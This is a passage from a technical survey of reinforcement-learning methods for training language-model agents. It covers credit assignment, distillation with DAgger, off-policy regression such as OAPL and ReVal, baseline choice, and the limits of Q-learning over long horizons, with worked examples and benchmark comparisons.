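A developer may have a more practical reason to choose a critic. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from deeplearning.ai, GLM-5.2's developers switched from GRPO to PPO because they split the model's very long attempts into pieces, which made averaging over a group awkward.

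### Testing a suspected turning point

One can also measure a state's value instead of predicting it, by letting the current policy continue from that state several times and counting the successes. Doing this at every turn would take far too much computing time. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, which does it for only one short passage per group.

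ProVer uses a separate language model, the judge, to compare a successful attempt with the failed ones and pick out up to four consecutive turns that may have decided the outcome. To measure their effect, ProVer restores the environment to its state just before those turns and runs eight new attempts from there, then does the same from the state just after them. If two of the first eight succeed and six of the second eight do, the turns raised the success rate by 0.5, and ProVer adds 0.5 to the advantage of every token in them. If the success rate stays the same or falls, ProVer leaves the advantages unchanged.

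Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. When the true rate is 50 percent both before and after a passage, chance produces a positive difference 40 percent of the time, and ProVer never subtracts anything to compensate. A good judge limits this problem by choosing better passages. On search questions, 58 to 72 percent of the passages judges chose earned a bonus, compared with 19.5 percent of passages chosen at random.

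Jung and colleagues trained models of 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. ProVer averaged 59.4 percent with the smaller model and 64.4 percent with the larger, compared with 54.1 and 60.1 percent for GRPO. Giving GRPO the same number of extra attempts did not help, so ProVer's benefit came from how it used those attempts. Asking a language model to grade actions directly gave 54.3 and 62.3 percent. GiGPO scored 55.5 and 59.9 percent, slightly above GRPO with the smaller model and slightly below with the larger, whereas Feng and colleagues had found clear gains with both of their models. The reported spread comes from evaluating each trained model repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

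With the 4-billion-parameter model, ProVer made each update take about 10 percent longer on ALFWorld and 60 percent longer on search questions. It also needs an environment that the system can save and restore, which is easy for a simulated kitchen and often possible for a code repository, but not for a live website. If hidden tests can run in the middle of an attempt, *ProCredit* (2026) offers an even simpler method. It reruns all the tests after every turn and bases the credit on the change in the fraction that pass. A turn spent finding the right file would earn no direct credit, because reading a file doesn't make any test pass.

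### Learning from a teacher

ProVer needs at least one success in a group, and GiGPO needs attempts with different outcomes. A stronger model can provide feedback even when a group meets neither condition. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu, 2025) compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where a player learns only who won. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates a teacher's trajectories, which is like watching a grandmaster whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student plays its own games and the teacher grades every move.

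The grade for a token depends on how probable each model finds it:

$$A_k = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}.$$

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is −2.3 when the teacher gives that token 0.05 and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. The update is otherwise an ordinary policy gradient. A trajectory of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 grades, whereas an outcome reward provides the same small amount of information regardless of the trajectory's length.

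The grades are less useful when the student is weak. If a student has a 10 percent chance at each turn of making a mistake it can't recover from, then on a 50-turn task it stays on track for nine turns on average and reaches the end only about once in 200 attempts. Most of the teacher's grades are for moves made after that mistake, and the student almost never gets feedback on how to continue from a good position late in the task.

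*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning method from 2011. At each turn, the system chooses at random whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher acts most of the time at first, and its share falls as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the system records what the teacher would have done, and the student learns to imitate that action.

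In the 50-turn example, if the teacher takes 80 percent of the turns and never goes off track, the risk per turn falls to 2 percent and 36 percent of attempts stay on track to the end. The student still takes some of the turns, so the data includes its mistakes and the teacher's responses to them. Plain imitation lacks those examples, and in the worst case its error grows with the square of the number of turns, because one early mistake can leave the student in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task. DAgger reduces this to linear growth.

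DAgger replaces the policy gradient with supervised training on the teacher's actions. It needs only the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each of the student's tokens, which isn't available for many commercial models.

Li, Qiang and colleagues trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested them on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

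| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO barely improved on the untrained models, but it used only 293 moderately difficult tasks, while the other methods used 2,338, so the table is weak evidence about GRPO itself. The comparison between DAgger and on-policy distillation is fairer. On a subset of 100 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 20 percent after about 3,000 training samples with DAgger and 13 percent with on-policy distillation, as one would expect if early failures were holding distillation back.

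Both methods depend on a teacher that can do the task and recover from the student's mistakes. If the teacher has the same weaknesses as the student, its grades will reinforce them, and neither method includes a reward that would favor a solution better than the teacher's. Developers can usually find a suitable teacher for a small model, but not for the strongest model available.

*AgentOPSD* (2026) avoids this through self-distillation, in which the teacher has information that the student lacks. It measures how much more or less probable the student's actions are under the teacher than under the student, and uses the differences to divide credit among turns. It doesn't need a stronger model, but a hint such as a reference solution helps only if the model can infer what it implies for each turn.

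## Replacing the policy gradient with off-policy regression

Importance weights, masks and aligned engines are all meant to recover the gradient that fresh data would have given. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, argue against that goal. They point out that importance weights add variance, while aligned engines generate text more slowly and leave policy lag in place. They propose minimizing a loss whose best solution is the same whichever policy generated the data. If this works, developers can train on attempts that are hundreds of updates old, and can reuse an attempt that took a lot of compute to generate several times.

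### From a reward to a regression target

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the attempts, and suppose for now that all the randomness comes from the model and none from the environment. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the solution, define

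$$V^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\right], \qquad \pi^*(\tau) = \mu(\tau)\, e^{(R(\tau) - V^*)/\beta}.$$

$V^*$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. Solving the second equation for $R(\tau)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $V^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $V^*$ is the best achievable value.

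The definition of $\pi^*$ also gives an equation for every trajectory that $\mu$ can produce, $\beta \log (\pi^*(\tau)/\mu(\tau)) = R(\tau) - V^*$. Training can fit this equation by least squares:

$$\sum_i \left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\mu(\tau_i)} - \big(R(\tau_i) - V^*\big) \right)^2.$$

Every term is zero at $\pi^*$. Sampling some trajectories more often changes how much each term counts, but the total stays zero, so the loss needs no importance weights.

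Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the old policy gives a right answer (reward 1) with probability 0.2 and a wrong one (reward 0) with probability 0.8. Then $V^* = \log(0.2e + 0.8) \approx 0.295$. The right answer's probability rises to $0.2\,e^{0.705} \approx 0.40$, and the wrong one's falls to $0.8\,e^{-0.295} \approx 0.60$. The solution would be the same if the data had nine right answers for every wrong one. The penalty limits how much the policy changes in each round, but the system can then load the new weights into the rollout engine and start again. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, so after five rounds its probability is 97 percent.

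The gradient of this loss resembles REINFORCE. Up to a constant factor, each trajectory's log-probability gradient gets multiplied by

$$R(\tau) - V^* - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},$$

an advantage that shrinks to zero as the policy approaches its target. The weight of the whole trajectory appears only as a logarithm, which avoids the exponential variance of exact weights. In the response of 8,619 tokens described earlier, the exact weight was off by a factor of more than a billion, or 21 nats. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, those 21 nats change the advantage by only 0.021.

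The Harvard CS 2824 lecture slides describe several methods that use this squared loss. REBEL compares two attempts at the same prompt, so that $V^*$ cancels. A\*PO estimates $V^*$ beforehand from eight attempts by a fixed reference policy. It then needs only one attempt per prompt, so no attempt has to wait for the rest of a group. The training of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, replaces $V^*$ with the group's average reward. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) explains that $V^*$ approaches the average reward when $\beta$ is very large and the highest reward when $\beta$ is very small.

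### OAPL

Ritter and colleagues call their version OAPL, for optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy. The two engines start with the same weights. The rollout engine generates groups of eight attempts and stores them in a buffer, and the training engine minimizes the squared loss on them at the same time. After $L$ updates, the rollout engine loads the new weights and the system empties the buffer, so the buffer only ever holds attempts from one policy. Each group supplies an estimate of $V^*$:

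$$\hat V = \beta \log \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R(\tau_i)/\beta}.$$

OAPL uses the rollout engine's probabilities for $\mu(\tau_i)$. The log-ratio therefore includes both policy lag and the training-inference mismatch, and OAPL doesn't clip or discard anything.

The mathematics experiment used a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. OAPL loaded new weights into the rollout engine every 50 updates. The GRPO runs used data at most one update old and importance weights to correct for the mismatch between engines. Over three runs each, OAPL did better than GRPO on all three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten tries at each problem. Entropy collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL, which probably helped OAPL most when the model had many tries. OAPL training also remained stable when new weights were loaded only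 every 100 updates.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Ritter and colleagues tried four settings of OAPL's own parameters and reported the best, but they describe no similar search for GRPO. They also averaged each run's highest accuracy, which hides any later decline.

For programming, they started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, an open model trained with a modified GRPO. They generated eight answers to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set, dropped the prompts with no correct answer, and trained for about 400 updates without refreshing the rollout engine. Then they generated new answers to 4,000 of the prompts and trained on those for four passes. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder for every number of tries per problem. OAPL used about 200,000 training samples and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's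 shorter early samples count as half.

The loss may not account for all of the threefold saving. Dropping unsolvable prompts saves samples under any algorithm. Ritter and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest LiveCodeBench score out of four, and in their tests DeepCoder scored below the 60.6 percent that its developers had reported. The experiment still shows that a model can learn from data 400 updates old without importance weights.

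OAPL can also train a model on the same attempts repeatedly. It made four passes over its second dataset, although on single-turn problems, whereas reusing batches hurt Pu and colleagues' policy-gradient runs in AppWorld. OAPL doesn't replay attempts from earlier rounds, because mixing attempts from different policies would spoil the estimate of $V^*$. In principle, a system could keep an old attempt if it recalculated the attempt's probability under the new $\mu$ and estimated $V^*$ from fresh attempts only.

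### Group-relative REINFORCE as one regression step

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, found that the usual policy-gradient update with a group baseline is already the first step of such a regression. They take the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference and define, for each attempt,

$$a_i = R(\tau_i) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\pi_t(\tau_i)}.$$

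At the optimum, every attempt at a prompt has the same $a_i$, namely $V^*$. A natural loss is therefore the sum of $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs. Before the first step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, the logarithms are zero, and the gradient of one pair is

$$-2\beta\,\big(R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_j)\big).$$

Adding up all the pairs in a group of $G$ attempts gives

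$$-2\beta G \sum_i \big(R(\tau_i) - \bar R\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. A step against this gradient is GRPO's update without the clipping or the division by the standard deviation. The derivation never assumes that $\pi_t$ produced the attempts, so they could come from any policy.

This explains why GRPO tolerates some old data, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated steps reach a good policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers, which have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in the old data. The average reward is 0.58, so multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives update weights of −0.17, +0.13 and +0.04. The second-best answer has the largest weight because the old policy gave it so often. The weights don't change while the data stays the same, so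 the policy converges to that answer.

Completing the regression avoids this mistake if $\beta$ is small enough. With $\beta = 0.1$, the solution gives the best answer a probability of 55 percent, and a second round with fresh data raises it to 90 percent.

In experiments on school arithmetic with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain REINFORCE collapsed when trained on old data. GRPO stayed stable, and removing its importance weights made almost no difference, so its stability came from clipping. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 sped up learning without making it unstable when the data was up to about 20 updates old. When all the data came from the initial model, faster learning was less stable. Importance weights may matter more without clipping, as they did in Li, Zhou and Lan's runs with stale weights.

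### Why old failures do more harm than old successes

If a model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. Suppose a model has learned to choose a good command with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01. An old success with the good command gives a gradient of only 0.01, but an old failure with the bad command gives 0.99. With fresh data, this large gradient would be rare because the model would rarely sample the bad command, but old data keeps producing it.

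Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, respond by lowering the baseline, which strengthens the push from successes and weakens the push from failures. For a policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers, with no importance weights, the average update to the logit of answer $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\big(R(y) - b\big) - (\bar R_\mu - b)\, \pi_\theta(y),$$

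where $b$ is the baseline and $\bar R_\mu$ is the old policy's average reward. If $b$ is below the average, the second term holds back answers that have become common, and training can settle on a mixture. At the average, the second term disappears and usually a single answer takes over. Above it, the second term changes sign and favors whatever is already common.

In the three-answer example, the best answer starts at 10 percent. The table shows its probability if each round trains to convergence on data from the previous round's policy:

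| Baseline | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 21% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 12% | 67% |
| 0.58 in round 1 (the average) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A baseline of 0.3 starts more slowly than a baseline of 0 but overtakes it by the tenth round. Any baseline from 0.4 up to the average permanently loses the best answer in the first round. Arnal and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with 100 answers and an average reward of about 0.54. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 ended with lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 250 updates between refreshes of the rollout engine. All seven runs that used the group average as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, with rewards of +1 and −1, made training more stable. It also beat GRPO on speed and final accuracy, though Arnal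 and colleagues say this needs further testing.

Yao, Chen and colleagues show that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate every old attempt, including the failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that guaranteeing stability generally requires a baseline as low as the worst reward, and that the model then learns nothing from failures.

The imitation term is a particular problem on hard tasks. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds and the baseline is set $s$ below the group's average reward, a success gets $1 - p + s$ and a failure gets $s - p$. On this scale, the shift that Arnal and colleagues used is 0.05, so failures get a positive advantage whenever fewer than 5 percent of attempts succeed. On the earlier 500-step task, most groups contain only failures,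 so the model would mostly learn to imitate failed attempts. The CoRPO method prevents this by setting a minimum for the baseline. On hard tasks, that puts the baseline above the average reward, where old data is most dangerous.

OAPL's baseline is also above the average, at 0.295 instead of 0.2 in the first example. The log-ratio term should keep OAPL stable, because a failure's advantage returns to zero once the failure is unlikely enough.

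### When the best solution depends on the data after all

The regression is independent of the sampler only if we know $V^*$, have data on the relevant trajectories, and have a model that can fit every equation at once.

The estimate of $V^*$ is too low on average, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean. In the first example, groups of eight give an average estimate of 0.279 instead of 0.295. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the bias is much larger. The average estimate is 0.70 instead of 0.84, mostly because one group in six contains no success and gives an estimate of zero. A low estimate has the same effect as lowering the baseline, so it may do little harm to stability. But if every attempt in a group fails, the regression target is no change in their probabilities. On the 500-step task, OAPL would therefore learn as little from most groups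 as GRPO does.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) analyses updates that combine a weight for each trajectory, a baseline for each prompt and an optional KL penalty. Such an update can stop at the best policy only if the weights are exact trajectory weights, up to a constant, or if it has a KL penalty and a baseline equal to $V^*$ at that point. The paper also bounds how far the fitted policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, but grows with a constant that measures how poorly the data covers the states that any allowed policy might visit. With a slightly lower baseline, the data only has to cover the policy one hopes to match, which is a better reason for lowering the baseline than the imitation argument.

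This guarantee can be weak for long trajectories. In text generation, a state is everything written so far, so the coverage constant contains the mean square of the weight for the whole text. This mean square can grow exponentially with length, which weakens the guarantee even though OAPL's gradient avoids the problem.

When a model can't fit all the equations, the best fit again depends on the mix of data. Suppose two situations require log-ratios of +1 and −1, but the model has to use the same value for both. The best value is +0.8 if 90 percent of the data comes from the first situation, and −0.8 if only 10 percent does. A large language model may have enough capacity to tell the situations apart, but a few hundred updates may not be enough to fit both.

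OAPL's own settings create a similar problem. Ritter and colleagues use a $\beta$ of 1 to estimate $V^*$ and a $\beta$ of 0.001 in the loss. In the first example, the loss then has a target of a 705-nat rise in the right answer's log-probability, although a rise of 1.6 nats would already make that answer certain. No policy can satisfy that equation, so the proof that the data source doesn't matter no longer applies. Presumably the policy stays near $\mu$ largely because each round has a limited number of updates. The slides list the choice of the two values as an open problem.

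The penalty still has some effect on long responses. If the probability of each token in a successful 10,000-token response rises by 2 percent, the log-ratio is about 200 nats and the advantage falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A 1,000-token response would need a rise of about 22 percent per token for the same effect. The penalty therefore limits the change per token more in long responses than in short ones, which matters for agents because their responses vary widely in length.

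### From single answers to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which the model writes one answer and receives one reward. Yao, Chen and colleagues also tested tool use, but only on single-turn examples. They extend their derivation to many turns by replacing each answer with a whole trajectory and cancelling the environment's probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that this kind of argument holds only in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always get the same response.

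Suppose an agent's only possible action is a search that succeeds at random half the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. With a $\beta$ of 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives success a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73 percent, which no change to the model can achieve. In a longer task, the equation attributes the search's luck to the agent's later actions. Even at the best policy, those actions get a positive advantage after a lucky search and a negative one after an unlucky search. With old data these errors don't cancel, so they pull the model toward the old policy after good luck and push it away after bad luck. The problem is smaller for a code repository in a fixed container, which is nearly deterministic, than for a live website or a human user.

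The main evidence on agents is *KARL* (2026), in which Databricks trains agents to search company documents and similar collections. According to the slides, it applies OAPL to GLM 4.5 Air, a large mixture-of-experts model, in three rounds, each with new training data. Some attempts run to 200 steps. Reusing them for many updates, and even in several experiments with different settings, means fewer have to be generated.

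The agent summarizes its history when the context gets too long. Training splits each attempt into segments at those points, gives every segment the final reward, and trains the summaries along with the searches. In one test, most of the improvement came from better summaries. The base model scored 44 percent. Using the trained model only for searches raised the score to 46 percent, using it only for summaries raised it to 54, and using it for both raised it to 57.

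*KARL* shows that off-policy regression can train an agent on long tasks, but its scores compare the trained model with its base model, so they don't show whether a policy gradient would have done worse. Applying the equation to each segment separately also departs from the derivation. If each of five segments satisfies the equation with the full reward, the log-ratio for the whole attempt is five times what the equation prescribes, so the trained policy can move further from the old one on attempts with more summaries.

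The regression doesn't solve credit assignment either. For each attempt, the equation fixes only the sum of the changes in log-probability over all the model's tokens. Training can satisfy it either by raising the probability of the decisive search or by slightly raising the probability of each of 200 irrelevant steps. Only comparisons with other attempts can distinguish these two updates, and long tasks provide few useful comparisons. Learning a value for every intermediate state with Bellman updates would provide an equation for each step.

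## Replacing the policy gradient with off-policy value learning

Q-learning is an older and more radical alternative to off-policy regression. It learns a value for every action in every situation, then favors the actions with the highest values. It can learn these values from stored data of any age.

### How value passes backwards

The value $Q^*(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

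$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. Training moves the network's prediction for the left side toward the right side, which a slightly older copy of the network computes. The target therefore contains a prediction too, and the name for training on such targets is bootstrapping. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the family of methods that work this way.

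Suppose a bug takes three steps to fix: open the right file, correct a function and submit. The stored data contains two attempts. In attempt A, the agent opened the right file, made a wrong edit and submitted it, for a reward of 0. Attempt B began with the file already open. The agent made the right edit and submitted it, for a reward of 1. All values start at 0, there is no discount, and each pass updates every action once, using the values from the pass before:

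| Action | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens the right file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A: makes the wrong edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: submits the wrong edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: makes the right edit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: submits the right edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither attempt went all the way from the bug report to a working fix, but the learned values now give a route that does. Opening the file has a value of 1, even though the only attempt that included it failed. Researchers call combining parts of different attempts in this way "stitching".

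Each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so the action can come from any policy without an importance weight. Averaging over next states also avoids the problem that random transitions cause for the trajectory-level equation of Ritter and colleagues.

Stitching is harder for language agents than it looks in the table, because an agent's state is usually its whole history, and two histories rarely match exactly. Attempt B helps attempt A only if the network gives similar values to similar histories.

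### ReVal: logits as values

Q-learning needs a value function, but a language model is a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that combining the two takes extra design work. A separate value network as large as the model would use a lot of memory. Finding the best action is also hard, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible turns of 100 tokens, far too many to compare. *Q-SFT*, an earlier attempt at Q-learning for language models, describes value-based methods for multi-turn tasks as particularly hard to scale to large language models.

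Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, make all three complaints about policy gradients and propose a method called ReVal in their place. It needs no second network because it treats the model's own logits as values. If $\ell_\theta(y, h)$ is the logit of token $y$ in context $h$, the model's probabilities satisfy

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = \ell_\theta(y,h) - V_\theta(h), \qquad V_\theta(h) = \log \sum_y e^{\ell_\theta(y,h)}.$$

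ReVal interprets the logit $\ell_\theta(y,h)$ as the value of writing $y$ in context $h$, and $V_\theta(h)$, a smooth maximum of the logits, as the value of the context. Adding 5 to every logit raises $V_\theta(h)$ by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model can store the context's value in its logits without changing what it writes.

The method compares the model with a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Let $D(h) = V_\theta(h) - V_{\text{ref}}(h)$ be the difference between their values for a context. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference, the Bellman error at token $k$ is

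$$e_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid h_k)} + D(h_k) - D(h_{k+1}) - \frac{r_k}{\beta}.$$

Ordinary value learning would square each of these errors. ReVal adds them up first and squares the total. Every $D$ except the first then cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the loss for a trajectory becomes

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + D(h_1) - \frac{R(\tau)}{\beta} \right)^2.$$

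Wang and colleagues describe this as a combination of stepwise signals, from the consistency of neighboring values, and a trajectory-level signal from the final reward. The stepwise signals are weaker than this suggests, because errors of +2 at one token and −2 at another add up to zero, and the loss corrects neither. The loss is the regression loss of the previous section with $\beta D(h_1)$ in place of $V^*$. OAPL estimates $V^*$ from a group of attempts, while ReVal learns it through the logits at the end of the prompt. ReVal therefore has the same difficulty with credit assignment as the regression, and it can't stitch attempts together as in the three-step example.

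Subtracting the reference model's value does fix a fault in ReVal's predecessor, TBRM, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*. TBRM's loss contains $V_\theta(h_1)$ instead of $D(h_1)$. This term is usually nonzero, so training changes the policy even when every reward is zero. ReVal's loss starts at zero in that case. Learning the prompt's value also seems to make training more stable. When Wang and colleagues removed that value and centered the rewards within each group instead, training was unstable at $\beta = 0.02$, where ReVal was stable.

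### ReVal against GRPO

The loss contains no probabilities from the rollout engine, so ReVal can mix responses from different rounds. In each round, ReVal generates 1,024 responses and adds them to a buffer that holds the latest 5,120, so a response leaves after five rounds. It makes one update on the new responses and another on a random sample from the buffer, so each response contributes to about two updates on average. This is modest reuse compared with OAPL's 400 updates on old data.

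The main experiments used mathematics problems, 650 rounds of training and responses of at most about 8,000 tokens. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 34.7% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | 25.7% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 39.6% |

ReVal's largest gains over GRPO were on GPQA, a set of science questions outside the training domain, where it led by more than four points with both models. Results on competition mathematics were mixed. With the smaller model, ReVal beat GRPO by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 0.6 on AIME 2025.

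ReVal's best-known figure, a 4.3-fold speedup, comes from training on one prompt at a time. On the hardest of three prompts, which the model initially solved 10 percent of the time, ReVal needed 9 rounds to reach a score of 95 and GRPO needed 33. On the full dataset, ReVal reached its best performance in 470 rounds, compared with 580 for GRPO, and the total time fell by about 18 percent from 7.5 hours. Even this comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage, because it used only one response per prompt, which left GRPO no group to compare each response with.

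As with OAPL, the effect of the penalty depends on the length of the response. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.002 for responses of about 5,000 tokens and to 0.02 for responses of about 600 tokens. If $\beta$ is too high, the model hardly learns, and if it is too low, training can collapse. No single value would suit an agent whose attempts range from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. The method also learns little from wrong answers, which mostly pull the model back toward the reference. To get more from them, Wang and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward when training the 7-billion-parameter model, but this requires waiting for the slowest attempt in the group, as GRPO does.

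### A critic that explains its judgment in words

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bootstrapping and applies it to turns. In its method, NLAC, the critic writes a short prediction of what will happen after an action and a comment on whether the action was good. A single language model acts as both the policy and the critic, with different prompts.

To build the critic's training target, the model reads the environment's actual response to an action, predicts from it in a few sentences how the rest of the task will go, and merges the response and the prediction into one description. The critic learns to write this description from the state and the action alone. This is a Bellman update in text, because the target combines one real step with a prediction about the rest.

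In NLAC, the model reads the critique, writes a better action, and then learns to produce that action directly through supervised training. This improves the policy without a policy gradient or a search for the best of all possible actions. In one customer-service example, a woman wants to exchange several items, but the rules allow only one change per order. The agent is about to submit the first exchange. The critic predicts that a second request will fail, so the revised action is to ask whether she wants to change anything else before submitting the exchange.

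Hong and colleagues tested NLAC on hard mathematics problems, on the game 20 Questions and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools. They trained on retail tasks from τ-bench and used its airline tasks only for testing. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Model and method | Mathematics | 20 Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PPO | 52.3% | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
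| 7 billion, GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| 7 billion, NLAC | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| 7 billion, NLAC with replay | 53.2% | 26.4% | 39% | 21% |
| 32 billion, PPO | 73.4% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| 32 billion, GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| 32 billion, NLAC | 72.7% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |
| 32 billion, NLAC with replay | 71.9% | 30.8% | 58% | 41% |

The small model improves a lot and the large one improves less, especially on airline tasks. On mathematics, which has only one turn and so nothing to bootstrap, PPO did slightly better with the large model. The replay version draws half of each batch from stored data, so it needs half as many new samples. It still did about as well as the version without replay, which is the best evidence here that value learning can reuse an agent's experience.

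Much of the benefit seems to come from the suggestions rather than from accurate values. The small model scored 42 percent on retail tasks when it rewrote its action, but only 29 percent when it instead sampled several actions and learned from the one with the best critique. Hong and colleagues had another model convert the critiques into probabilities of success. On retail tasks, these probabilities explained 33 percent of the variance in outcomes, up from 18 percent before training. An ordinary numerical critic, trained on the final rewards of the same attempts without bootstrapping, explained 41 percent.

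NLAC is also brittle. In every run, the model gradually lost the ability to follow the critic's and the reviser's instructions, and the score eventually fell to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before the collapse. Extra penalties for moving away from the original model prevented it, but training for longer then brought little improvement.

### Why bootstrapping has its own problem with length

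The main objection to this approach comes from Seohong Park, who works mainly on off-policy learning himself. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), he argues that current Q-learning won't handle tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Each step's learning target includes a prediction that is partly wrong, so errors accumulate as they pass back from later steps to earlier ones.

Taking a maximum over predictions is one source of such errors. Suppose an agent always has two equally good actions, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The larger estimate is too high three times out of four, so on average the maximum overestimates by 0.025. If every step adds this much, the total is 0.25 after 10 steps and 2.5 after 100, though the task's reward is at most 1. Capping the predictions at 1 wouldn't restore the correct ranking of actions.

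Policy gradients are less affected by this because they can use the actual final reward, though this adds noise. Park points out that AlphaGo, OpenAI's Dota 2 player and the main reinforcement-learning methods for language models all succeeded without one-step TD learning. This evidence is only suggestive, since the developers may have had other reasons for their choices.

The experiments in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) are stronger evidence. Park, Frans and colleagues trained simulated robots to move blocks, solve button puzzles and walk through a maze, using only stored data. They collected up to a billion steps of data per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and checked that the same kind of data was good enough to solve smaller versions of the tasks. Four standard methods, one of them plain imitation, often stopped improving well below full success, and all four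 failed completely at moving eight blocks. Using networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem, nor did changing the learning rate, batch size and other settings.

A toy task shows the cause more directly. An agent moves along a row of states, each with one right and one wrong action, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. Park and colleagues compared one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up the rewards from 64 real steps before using a prediction. In a row of 4,096 states, the one-step version passes value back through 4,096 predictions, while the 64-step version uses only 64. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the row grew. Its errors also increased with distance from the goal. A bigger network or a lower learning rate made little difference.

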